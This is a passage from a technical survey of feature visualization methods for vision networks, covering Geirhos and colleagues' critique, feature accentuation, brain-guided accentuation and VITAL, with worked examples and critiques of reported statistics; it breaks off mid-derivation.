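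The method Geirhos and colleagues used to compare layers may also count against optimized images. The 802,816 values are 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so they record where each feature occurs as well as whether it occurs. Two photographs with a cat in opposite corners will produce different activations in an early layer even though both contain fur and paws. This pulls s_same towards s_diff, so the rescaling divides by a small number. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping layers where the two differed by less than 0.01 and smoothing the curve over seven neighbouring layers. But an optimized image often repeats its motif across the frame, and this layout still lowers its score. Averaging each channel over its positions before ranking would compare content alone.

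Geirhos and colleagues tested whether optimized images fail because the network has never seen anything like them. They repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models lose roughly 10 to 15 percent in accuracy on it. NINCO shares no classes with ImageNet. In both sets, photographs of the same class resembled one another far more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore do not explain the failure. But both sets have the colours, contrast and frequencies of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimized images may lie much further from the training data than NINCO does. Running the same check on MACO's images would show how much the frequency content contributes.

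They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence covers only the 2017 recipe. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that images optimized from a photograph instead of noise can score far better on a similar check, so the failure is not inherent to gradient ascent.

Even an optimized image that activates a network as natural images do can mislead readers about what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cows that always stand on grass. A unit in it may respond only to the grass, while its optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass. They also showed that someone who controls a model's weights can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

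### What the extremes reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a perfect optimizer would be enough for a reader to predict a unit's activations. They model a unit as a function f that takes an image of d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The reader sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations, and may use any rule D to predict f on every other image. The error is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations over all possible images.

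One rule needs no insight at all. Guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that, for any rule D and any unit f, there is another unit f′ of the same kind with the same extreme images and activations, for which

```
‖f′ − D(x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2
```

The symbol on the left stands for the largest gap over all images. So no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint. A second theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a correct answer even on the easier task of saying whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

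An image with only two pixels, p and q, is enough to see why. Consider these two units:

```
f(p, q) = 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1
g(p, q) = 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9
```

Both f and g reach their highest value, 1, at p = 1, q = 0, and their lowest value, 0, at p = 0, q = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But f responds mostly to a bright p, and g mostly to a dark q. When both pixels are 1, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The best image for each unit shows a bright p next to a dark q, and you can't tell from it which pixel matters more. Real units have the same problem when their optimized images contain both eyes and fur, as the image for GoogLeNet's dog-head unit did.

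The guarantee returns only under very strong assumptions:

| What one knows about the unit | Do the extremes guarantee a prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a trained neural network | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No |
| It can't change faster than a known, small rate | Only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
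| It is affine, with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The row on rates holds because, if the activation changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, every image within (f_max − f_min)/(2L) of the best one must have an activation closer to the maximum than to the minimum. But two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels that differ by 0.3 in a typical colour value are about 116 apart. With activations from 0 to 1, L would have to be below about 0.0043 for this guarantee to cover a photograph at that distance. The activations of ordinary networks change much faster than this in some directions, which is why adversarial examples exist. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lower rate goes together with adversarial robustness, which is a reason to expect optimized images to be more reliable for robust networks.

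The theorem is a worst-case result: it shows that a misleading unit exists for every rule, not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. The error is also measured over all possible images, most of which are noise that nobody needs to make predictions about. Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument also applies to the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most, because two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on all the others. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer either optimized images or top photographs, but it does give a reason to look at images of middling activation as well.

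Geirhos and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that a simple unit should be easier to understand from its visualization. They used 84 GoogLeNet units, and earlier experiments had measured how well people understood each one. Starting from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most, they ran gradient ascent and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a linear function. Larger angles in the first steps went with lower human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure, the distance of the run from a straight line, showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker still because there were several versions of the measure to choose from.

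### Can an image on a different path still inform?

A cartoon cat shares few edges and textures with a photograph of a cat, but it still shows much of what people look for in a cat. Similarly, an optimized image might activate the early layers in unusual ways and still be informative, because it could contain something that the unit uses.

An experiment by Borowski and colleagues supports this reply. People who saw optimized images for a channel did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it strongly. Geirhos and colleagues answer that this result is compatible with their theorem. A person's way of reading such images may happen to work for a particular unit, but for each such unit there is another with the same optimized images for which it fails, and the person can't know in advance which of the two they are dealing with.

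That answer is correct about guarantees, but it doesn't explain the result. If misleading units were as common as well-behaved ones, people would gain nothing on average. People's success across many channels suggests that training on ImageNet favours units they can interpret, at least in GoogLeNet. It is less clear how much they can interpret. Borowski and colleagues tested the easiest case, pairing a photograph from the very top of the channel's range with one from the very bottom. In the 2023 MACO study, images from the Fourier method gave people no significant advantage in predicting logits.

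The rise in path similarity in the last third of GoogLeNet supports the reply less than it seems to. A logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the final layer, so an optimizer can't raise it without raising the activations with large positive weights. Optimizing a logit therefore produces some agreement with photographs near the output. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that similar activations in late layers can arise along different paths.

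The disagreement comes largely from different uses of the image. An optimized image can show that some input drives a unit to an extreme value even if it takes a different path through the network than natural images do, and finding an unusual path may be the goal. But it helps explain why a classifier called a particular photograph a shark only if the same mechanism is at work in both images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. In the work on typographic attacks on CLIP, hypotheses likewise came from neurons and were tested on photographs.

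### A predicted face area driven through a 40-block transformer

The measurements above come from convolutional networks of modest size. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized images through a far larger model, the ViT-G version of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer with 40 blocks and a token width of 1,408 that learned from video without labels. Their targets were outputs of a second network, TRIBE v2, rather than units of the transformer itself. TRIBE v2 takes V-JEPA 2's activations at two layers as input and predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain would respond in an fMRI scanner.

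One of the targets was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent averaged the 104 points that cover it and minimized

```
loss = −(mean over the face area) + (mean over all other points) + 0.001 · ‖S‖²
```

where S holds the image's Fourier coefficients. The middle term is there because TRIBE v2's predictions for nearby regions rise and fall together, so that maximizing the face area alone tends to activate much of the visual system. The image was a single greyscale still, repeated to fill the 64 frames that V-JEPA 2 expects. Its Fourier grid had only 64 by 64 entries, for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. That allows at most 32 waves across the image, so the optimizer could not use any pattern finer than about 8 pixels per wave. Each run took 3,000 steps.

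| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise, average of five images | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image, greyscale | 0.339 |
| Optimized image, colour | 0.343 |

The optimized image raised predicted activity in the face area about four times as much as the photograph did. A strict activation ratio would compare it with the strongest of many photographs, but this comparison uses one portrait. If the best photograph in a large collection reached 0.2, the ratio would be 1.7. The ratio also depends on where zero is set, because TRIBE v2 predicts a signal relative to its average. Measured from the noise images instead, the ratio to the original photograph is 3.6. Bladon and Bent present the photograph and the drawing only as a rough indication of scale.

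All five runs for the face area produced facial features, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. An image can therefore far exceed a natural activation and remain recognizable, even in a transformer of this size. The tight limit on fine detail is probably a large part of the reason. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, which triples the number of variables, the activation hardly changed, but a tinted high-frequency texture covered the face. They judge that this texture accounts for part of the colour image's score. Two images with nearly equal activations can therefore differ greatly in how much of the activation comes from the face, and neither the ratio nor the percentile would show this difference.

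The image from the run with the highest activation was also not clearly the most face-like, and in their figure Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five results with the clearest face their method had produced. They advise choosing representative images by eye. This is reasonable for a region with a known function, but for a unit whose function is unknown it would favour whatever the researcher expects to find.

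Some images optimized for other regions were not specific to their targets. An image optimized for V3, an early visual area, gave a higher prediction for the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than for V3 (0.179). The image for V2 similarly gave a higher prediction for V1 (0.158) than for V2 (0.138), although Bladon and Bent list V3 as the only such case. The images for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, showed parallel lines that Bladon and Bent decline to interpret further.

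Nobody showed these images to people in a scanner, so the results apply to the two networks and not to the brain. The results also don't show which network caused the excess. Bladon and Bent attribute it to directions in V-JEPA 2 that respond to faces, but TRIBE v2 could equally have extrapolated from activations outside its training data. Comparing V-JEPA 2's activations on the optimized image with those on many face photographs, block by block, would help to separate these explanations.

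### Few measurements on other vision transformers

Published activation-range measurements for other vision transformers appear to be scarce. The 2023 ablation of MACO gives logits for FlexiViT, but these are hard to interpret without the logits for photographs of the same classes. A single pass over the validation set would record the missing values for all units.

The appropriate measure depends on the unit. A ratio of activations is meaningful for a feed-forward neuron in a ViT, because GELU turns large negative inputs into values close to zero and never outputs less than about −0.17. A percentile is safer for a coordinate of the residual stream, which has no such lower bound and whose sign is arbitrary.

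Layer normalization also limits the ratio for feed-forward neurons. Before the feed-forward layer, a ViT rescales every token to a fixed spread. Apart from a learned scale and shift, which one can absorb into the neuron's weights and bias, a token in ViT-B/16 always has a length of √768, or about 27.7. The neuron's input is the dot product of this token with its weight vector w, plus the bias, so it can't exceed 27.7 · ‖w‖ plus the bias. If the bias is negligible and the best photograph contains a patch whose token has a cosine of 0.3 with w, no optimized image could raise that neuron at any patch by more than a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An image near this limit would have tokens that point almost exactly along w and hold little else, whereas a token from a photograph carries many features at once.

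## Feature accentuation: starting the optimization from a real photograph

A unit may respond to a photograph for no obvious reason. An image optimized from noise often doesn't explain the response, because the photograph may contain nothing that looks like the optimized image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), by Chris Hamblin and colleagues, instead starts the optimization from the photograph, called the seed image. The optimization exaggerates whatever in the photograph activates the unit, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original.

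### The loss

If x₀ is the seed image, the method looks for

```
z* = arg max over z of [ f_v(τ(x)) − λ ‖ f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀)) ‖ ],   x = F⁻¹(z)
```

Here f_v is the unit's activation, f_ℓ is the list of all activations in an earlier layer ℓ, τ is a random augmentation, and z holds the image's Fourier coefficients. The search begins at the seed photograph's coefficients. The second term measures how differently layer ℓ responds to the current image and the photograph.

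Each optimization step applies the same augmentation to both images. If the crop of the optimized image showed an iguana's head while the crop of the seed showed its tail, the distance would mostly reflect the difference between a head and a tail.

Hamblin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GoogLeNet and penalized the distance in mixed3a, the first of its nine Inception modules. A typical run takes 100 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 and averages the loss over 16 augmented copies per step. A learning rate that works when starting from noise can be too high here, because the image may move far from the photograph in the first few steps and never return.

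### The strength of the penalty

The constant λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the seed. Suppose a change to the image would raise a logit by 10 and move the activations in layer ℓ by a distance of 50. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 5, so the change improves the objective, but at λ = 1 the penalty is 50, which outweighs the gain. The gain and the penalty are equal at λ = 0.2.

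Because the penalty is proportional to distance, not distance squared, even the smallest change is penalized at the full rate λ. If λ exceeds the largest gain in activation per unit of distance near the photograph, no small change improves the objective and the image stays as it was. A squared penalty would always permit some change, because it increases very slowly near the photograph.

This agrees with what Hamblin and colleagues observed. Above a range of λ that they call the sensitive region, the result looks identical to the photograph, and below it, the result looks like a run with no penalty. To find this region, they accentuated 50 random photographs towards their second-highest logit in GoogLeNet and VGG11, with λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, and measured how far each result ended up from its seed in layer ℓ. The region varied much less between photographs than between the two networks.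 One can therefore usually tune λ once for a given layer of a network, but a value tuned for one network is of little use in another.

### Layer, crops and parameterization

Earlier methods of this kind often penalized pixel distance from the starting photograph. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the problem with three grey images, each 224 by 224 pixels. Two have uniform brightness, 0.50 and 0.52, and the third alternates between those values in stripes. The two plain images are 0.02 × 224, or 4.48, apart, but the striped image is only 3.17 from each of them because it differs from either at half the pixels. By pixel distance, the striped image is therefore closer to each plain image than they are to each other, although a person would see the stripes and might not be able to tell the plain images apart.

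The early layers of a network contain edge detectors and separate the stripes from the plain greys. A penalty in pixel space penalizes faint patterns only weakly, so the optimizer spreads them across the whole image, including the background. A penalty in an early layer penalizes them more heavily, so the changes concentrate on the parts of the photograph that affect the unit. A penalty in a deep layer is too permissive because these layers discard much of an image's detail, and new objects appear that have no basis in the photograph.

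The crops range from 5 to 99 percent of the image and are positioned uniformly at random, while MACO's are concentrated near the centre. Small crops sharpen the result because the optimizer works on enlarged details. But using only small crops scatters miniature versions of the feature over the image, so each batch of 16 mixes all sizes. Adding noise turned out to be optional, and a large amount makes the penalty dominate the optimization so completely that the photograph doesn't visibly change.

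Hamblin and colleagues also compared three parameterizations. Optimizing pixels gave adversarial noise. The Fourier parameterization gave meaningful changes, and they used it for everything else. They adapted MACO by fixing the Fourier magnitudes to those of the seed image instead of the ImageNet average, so that an unusual photograph isn't forced into an average spectrum. The images were still slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier ones, and they suspect that the constraint is too tight for feature accentuation.

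### The iguana and the school bus

A photograph of an iguana activates several of GoogLeNet's class logits, including one for terrapins, a kind of turtle. Accentuating each of these logits produces a different version of the animal, and comparing these versions with the original suggests what each class has in common with an iguana.

The same procedure also works for logits that the photograph strongly inhibits. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus", the iguana photograph changed substantially, although the original had strongly inhibited that logit. A photograph that already shows a perfect example of the feature would hardly change, because it is already near a maximum. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature was present in the original photograph.

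To fix this, they masked the accentuated image to show only the regions where the original photograph activated the unit. The mask can come from any attribution method. For logits they used Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activation maps, weighting each by its influence on the logit. For hidden channels they used the channel's own activation map.

Attribution maps usually scale each image by its own values, which would bring the problem straight back. The strongest region for "school bus" in the iguana photograph would appear at full intensity, however weak it was. Hamblin and colleagues instead collect the attribution values from many photographs and choose two percentiles of the whole collection, P₁ and P₂. A value u then becomes

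```
mask(u) = 0                        if u ≤ P₁
mask(u) = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)     if P₁ < u < P₂
mask(u) = 1                        if u ≥ P₂
```

For example, if P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 6, a region with a value of 4 is half visible. If the school bus map peaks at 0.3 on the iguana, the mask correctly hides the entire image. A photograph full of bananas may have values above 6 everywhere, in which case the mask hides nothing. The researcher still chooses the two percentiles, and a lower P₁ makes weak evidence visible.

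A photograph with a modest activation could also contain both strong excitatory and strong inhibitory evidence, and an accentuated image alone wouldn't reveal that. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin et al., 2024) studies images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, and splits each image into an excitatory and an inhibitory component.

### Path similarity above that of photographs

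Hamblin and colleagues repeated the path check of Geirhos and colleagues, which compares the activations an optimized image causes in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They chose 50 random classes and accentuated the 1,751 validation photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly, each towards its own class, with five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10). They compared activations using Pearson correlation and left out each accentuated image's correlation with its own seed, which would be trivially high.

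Images optimized from noise again scored badly. With a suitable λ, the accentuated images correlated more closely with photographs of their class, on average, than those photographs correlated with one another. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural".

The score shouldn't be read as a sign that these images are more natural than photographs. Suppose a layer's response to each photograph is a part shared by the whole class plus an equally large part specific to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation doubles the shared part and leaves the rest alone, the correlation with an ordinary photograph rises to

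```
2 / √((4 + 1) · (1 + 1)) = 0.63
```

A caricature of a class can thus score higher than real examples of it. By the same calculation, the result does support the claim that the optimizer strengthened activations that photographs of the class share.

The good score comes partly from the starting photograph, because an optimizer that changed nothing would return an image of the right class and match the natural level exactly. The penalty also directly keeps early-layer activations close to the photograph's. Starting from a photograph isn't enough by itself, since runs without the penalty drifted away from natural paths towards those of ordinary feature visualizations. Very strong penalties gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. The choice of layer ℓ had little effect on the score, though the earliest and latest layers tested did slightly worse than the rest.

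Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether the images depend on what the network has learned. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards its four highest logits while randomizing the weights of more and more layers. At first the photograph changed towards seemingly random targets, as expected. With more layers randomized, it stopped changing because the penalty outweighed the activation at the fixed λ of 0.1.

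### Misclassified photographs

The most practical use is finding out why a classifier got a photograph wrong. In one case, the network had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating the truck logit suggested the network had mistaken the shop's wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In another case, it had labelled a picture of archery as a chainsaw, apparently because the orange-tipped arrows resembled the handle and their grey shafts the blade.

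These explanations are plausible and specific enough to test. One could paint over the curtain and check whether the truck logit falls more than it does after painting over an equal area elsewhere. Hamblin and colleagues report no such test, and their path experiment doesn't cover these cases because it used only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

They also acknowledge that the penalty, like MACO's constraint, can hide a spurious feature, because an image that shows the feature clearly may have to be far from the seed.

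### The human test and its p-value

The human test covered 50 random units in mixed4e, a later layer of GoogLeNet. For each unit, Hamblin and colleagues picked a target, an image crop that activated the unit strongly but whose mixed4e activations were very different from those of the crop that activated it most. Participants then chose which of two new crops activated the unit. The two crops were about equally similar to the target, but one gave an activation of zero.

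One group saw the unit's top-activating crop as an explanation, one saw an accentuated version of the target, and one saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top-activating crop | 55.9 | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated target | 58.4 | 4.98 | 22 |

People without an explanation were at chance, so the trials were hard enough to leave room for an explanation to help.

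Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation gave better accuracy on average across units (p = .021, two-sample t-test). They don't identify the second sample there or in the appendix, and the standard errors in the table can't produce this value. With those errors, comparing accentuation with no explanation would give a p of about .25, and comparing it with the top-activating crop would give about .7. The errors are what one would expect if each participant had answered a single yes-or-no question (the groups had 98, 97 and 98 people), but participants evidently answered many, since the researchers excluded people with outlying accuracy.

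Two readings of the p-value fit the numbers:

- The test compares people, and accentuation is set against the top-activating crop. If everyone answered all 50 trials, luck alone would spread individual scores by about 7 points, and a gap of 2.5 points between groups of this size would give a p close to .02.
- The test compares units, and accentuation is set against no explanation. A gap of 8.1 points would give .021 if accuracy varied between units by about 17 points, which is believable.

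Accentuation beats no explanation under both readings, but it beats the photograph only under the first. Even then, the result would apply only to new people judging the same 50 units, and a claim about the method needs testing on new units. The counts in the last column are also weak evidence, since an even split would give each explanation about 18. They add up to 53 rather than 50, presumably because of ties.

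The design also favours accentuation because the target was chosen to be unlike the top-activating crop, which makes that crop a poor explanation. A stricter test would compare accentuation with the strongly activating crop that most resembles the target.

### Counterfactual images

Accentuation is closely related to visual counterfactual explanations, which show how a photograph would have to change for a model to assign it to another class. A "terrapin" counterfactual for the iguana photograph would be a similar picture that the classifier labels a terrapin. Accentuation raises the activation without aiming to change the label, and it works for hidden units, which have no labels.

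Earlier attempts to optimize a photograph with an ordinary classifier tended to fail in one of two ways. Without a constraint, hallucinated shapes spread over the whole image, as in Google's 2015 DeepDream pictures. With a tight constraint on pixels, the label changed but the photograph looked the same, as in Zhu and Cangelosi's adversarial run. According to Hamblin and colleagues, researchers had gotten convincing counterfactuals only by using adversarially trained classifiers or by guiding the search with a generative model, such as a diffusion model.

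Both solutions make the result harder to interpret. An adversarially trained classifier has different weights from the ordinary one, so its counterfactuals explain a different model. With a diffusion model, the generator again supplies part of the picture. Accentuation uses only the network under study, and Hamblin and colleagues claim to be the first to get high-quality counterfactuals this way. But most of the realism comes from the seed photograph, so a realistic result is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

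### Transformers

Hamblin and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, not transformers. Besides GoogLeNet, they show accentuated images for logits of AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. They tuned λ for each network, applied the penalty about a quarter of the way through the network, and kept the other settings unchanged.

Later work has extended the method to transformers. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2 Base and used accentuation to illustrate them. For each feature, they started from the photographs that activate it most and ran 1,024 steps with MACO's parameterization, ten times as many as in the original recipe.

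*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in a photograph except on a particular object, and which DINOv2's classification layer uses. A mask based on the activation map would reveal the surroundings and hide the object, although the object may be what determines the pattern. In a transformer, attention can make a feature active in one place because of something in another, so an activation map locates the cause less reliably than in a convolutional network.

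*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) produces similar pictures without optimizing an image, but their quality depends on the reconstruction. It raises and lowers the activation of a sparse feature, reconstructs the image from each result, and places both reconstructions beside the original in a prompt to identify the visual property that changed.

### Tests on neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have run the most demanding tests of accentuation. They fit a linear regression that predicts the response of a brain area or a single neuron from the activations in one layer of a network. The regression weights form a direction in that layer's activation space, and accentuation can edit a photograph to move its activations along that direction, just as it can edit one to change the activation of a single unit.

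Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, applied feature accentuation to human brain areas, using fMRI data and an AlexNet. Accentuating a photograph of several people in a room for the fusiform face area exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Accentuating it for the parahippocampal place area removed the people and emphasized the walls. The brain responses were only predicted, since nobody had yet shown the images to people in a scanner.

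In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed such images to macaques and recorded from face-selective areas. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one; the two networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. From each of ten photographs they made 11 versions meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing by set amounts, and presented them the next day. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured responses, averaged over five recording sites, was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey the values were 0.71 and 0.31.

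The images from the adversarially trained network emphasized the contours of faces, while those from the standard network changed local textures such as hair and fur. The standard network's images may still show correctly what the regression relied on, but the experiment suggests that the neurons relied on something else.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger version with five macaques and ten networks, including vision transformers. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well but produced clearly different accentuated images. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and ViT controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 for some recording channels. How a network is trained therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a transformer.

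*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the gap between prediction and control. Prediction multiplies the regression weights w by the features x of natural images, while accentuation moves the image along w. Suppose a coarse feature has a variance of 100 across photographs and a fine feature has a variance of 0.01. A neuron responds only to the coarse feature, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression estimates (1, 3). On photographs, the wrong weight adds a variance of only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the prediction, compared with 100 from the correct weight, so nobody would notice the error.

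Accentuation exposes the regression's error. A step of length 1 along (1, 3) changes the coarse feature by 0.32 and the fine one by 0.95, so the regression predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 3.16, but it rises by only 0.32. In real photographs, the features with little variance are mostly high spatial frequencies, and the networks that failed to control neurons did tend to produce changes at high frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that accentuation needs new versions that keep the image within the range of natural images as it changes. Starting from a photograph and adding a penalty in an early layer evidently don't guarantee this for every network.

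## Matching natural activation statistics instead of maximizing: VITAL

Feature accentuation keeps an optimized image close to one photograph, whereas VITAL (Görgün et al., ICCV 2025) uses many. Instead of maximizing an activation, VITAL starts from noise and changes the image until the activations in several layers are distributed like those from a set of reference photographs. An image that repeats a cat's eye thirty times may strongly activate the "cat" logit, but VITAL's loss penalizes it because it gives an eye detector far more high values than a photograph of a cat does.

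### Sort-matching

A simple way to compare two distributions is to compare their means and variances. Görgün and colleagues found that activations do not consistently follow a standard shape such as a bell curve, so they compare the complete lists of values. Their technique, sort-matching, comes from research on style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. For one channel in one layer, it works like this:

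1. Read the channel's value at every position of the image being optimized, and rank the values.
2. Read the same channel's values on a reference photograph, and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Give each position the reference value of the same rank as its target.
4. Compute the mean squared difference between the values and their targets.

Suppose the channel has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) at three positions, and the sorted reference values are (0.1, 0.4, 0.6). The smallest value, 0.2, gets the target 0.1, the largest gets 0.6 and the middle one gets 0.4, so the targets in their original order are (0.1, 0.6, 0.4). The loss is

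```
(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.11 / 3 ≈ 0.037
```

Because the targets are treated as constants, backpropagation passes only through the image's own activations. All three values are too high here, and the gradient on the second is three times as large as on each of the others.

When it has several reference photographs, VITAL sorts each photograph's values separately and then averages them rank by rank. For instance, the sorted values (0, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) from two photographs average to the targets in the example. The average may not match any real photograph. If a grass channel has the value 1 at a third of the positions in half of the photographs and 0 everywhere in the other half, the target is 0.5 at a third of the positions, a weaker activation than in any photograph that contains grass.

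The full loss adds up the mismatch over all channels and several layers, with a weight w for each layer, and includes two weak penalties on the image:

```
loss(x) = Σ_l w_l · MSE_l(x) + α · TV(x) + β · ‖x‖₂
```

Görgün and colleagues optimize a single 224×224-pixel image with Adam at a learning rate of 1.0, shifting it randomly at each step. Like MACO, VITAL computes a transparency map.

Sorting discards the position of every value and treats each channel separately, so if a layer has one channel for eyes and another for noses, the loss is the same wherever the eyes and noses are. Only deeper channels that respond to whole faces can enforce the arrangement. Görgün and colleagues blame the loss for unrealistic structure in two of their images, a Persian cat from a ResNet-50 and a husky from ViT-L/32. In their conference slides, they also list poor spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid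 objects, as a limitation.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) classify VITAL as activation maximization, together with MACO and the 2017 recipe. They attribute two biases to all three methods, a mismatch with typical natural images and artifacts of the regularization. The classification is loose, since VITAL's loss contains no activation to maximize and targets the mismatch directly. But VITAL does produce one optimized image per run instead of sampling from a distribution, and its averaged targets can make that image differ from every photograph.

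### Choosing references and layers

For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into crops, rank the crops by the channel's average activation and keep the top 50, with at most one per photograph.

The VITAL paper tested which layers to match on a ResNet-50. Matching only an early layer reproduced colours and textures. Deeper layers added shape and structure, but also more high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last blocks was enough for good images, but the main experiments used five layers.

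The layer weights differ between networks. Most are 1, but the last block has a weight of 100 in DenseNet121, the first block 10 in ConvNeXt, and the last block 0.1 in ViT-L/32. Sort-matching itself has no parameters, but someone who applies VITAL to a new model may have to tune these weights.

For the two vision transformers, the five layers are the patch projection and some of the encoder blocks. If a channel in these layers is one coordinate of the token vectors, VITAL compares distributions along axes that have no special role in the architecture, and rotating the axes would change the loss. This dependence on the axes is probably less harmful than it is when maximizing a single residual coordinate, because VITAL matches all 1,024 coordinates at once.

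### Relevance weighting for hidden units

The crops that most strongly activate a hidden unit often share things that the unit ignores. A neuron that detects dog ears may have top crops full of grass, and matching their activations would put grass into the optimized image. The image would then lose its main advantage over top-activating examples.

Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply every activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the unit's activation back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to how much they contributed. Suppose an ear channel has an activation of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5 on a crop, while a grass channel has an activation of 0.8 and a relevance of 0. VITAL then matches the values 0.45 and 0, so the loss does not push the image toward grass. It also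 does little to remove grass that doesn't contribute to the neuron's activation, because the product is 0 either way. Irrelevant areas stay close to their initial noise, and the transparency map hides them.

LRP's attributions are estimates, and a different attribution method can give a different image. Görgün and colleagues show results with Guided Backpropagation in place of LRP. They also start LRP from a direction instead of a single neuron, which lets VITAL illustrate the concepts that CRAFT extracts from a layer.

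To test the images optimized for hidden units, they compared how strongly 90 ResNet-50 neurons responded to these images and to each neuron's 50 most activating photographs. The AUC in this table is the probability that a randomly chosen optimized image activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from those 50.

| Method | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 0.556 | 0.159 |
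| Fourier | 0.307 | −0.812 |
| MACO | 0.256 | −0.968 |

A method that imitates the top photographs should have an AUC near 0.5. The other two values are surprising because the methods that maximize activation scored below the photographs on ResNet-50, after far exceeding them on GoogLeNet. Either ResNet-50 is much harder to optimize for, or the settings were poorly suited to the two older methods.

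These results all come from ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues leave transformer-specific relevance propagation to future work, so there are no published VITAL images for the hidden units of a vision transformer yet.

### How often classifiers recognize the images

To test class visualizations, Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and counted how often the visualized network assigned them to the intended class. The main comparison includes DeepInversion, which optimizes an image for a class while matching stored means and variances of activations, and which does not work on ViTs. Their supplement adds Plug-In Inversion (PII) as a baseline, which optimizes an image for a class under a set of augmentations.

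| Top-1 accuracy of the visualized network (%) | VITAL | PII | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.90 | 100 | 100 | 29.43 | 21.30 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 99.97 | 100 | – | 66.07 | 60.07 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.93 | 100 | 100 | 9.20 | 15.53 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.80 | 100 | – | 44.33 | 25.30 |
| ViT-L/32 | 89.60 | 100 | – | 24.87 | 17.03 |

VITAL beats MACO and the Fourier method by a wide margin on every network, but PII does at least as well as VITAL on all five. The main table omits PII, which makes VITAL's lead on the transformers look larger than it is. PII and DeepInversion optimize for the correct classification, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of quality.

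VITAL's score on ResNet-50 is also close to guaranteed. The network averages each channel of its last block over all positions, giving a vector m(x), and computes the logits as W·m(x) + b. If sort-matching succeeds exactly in the last block, each channel's average on the new image equals the mean of its averages on the references. Because the logits are linear in m(x),

```
logits(x) = average of logits(x_i) over the reference photographs x_i
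```

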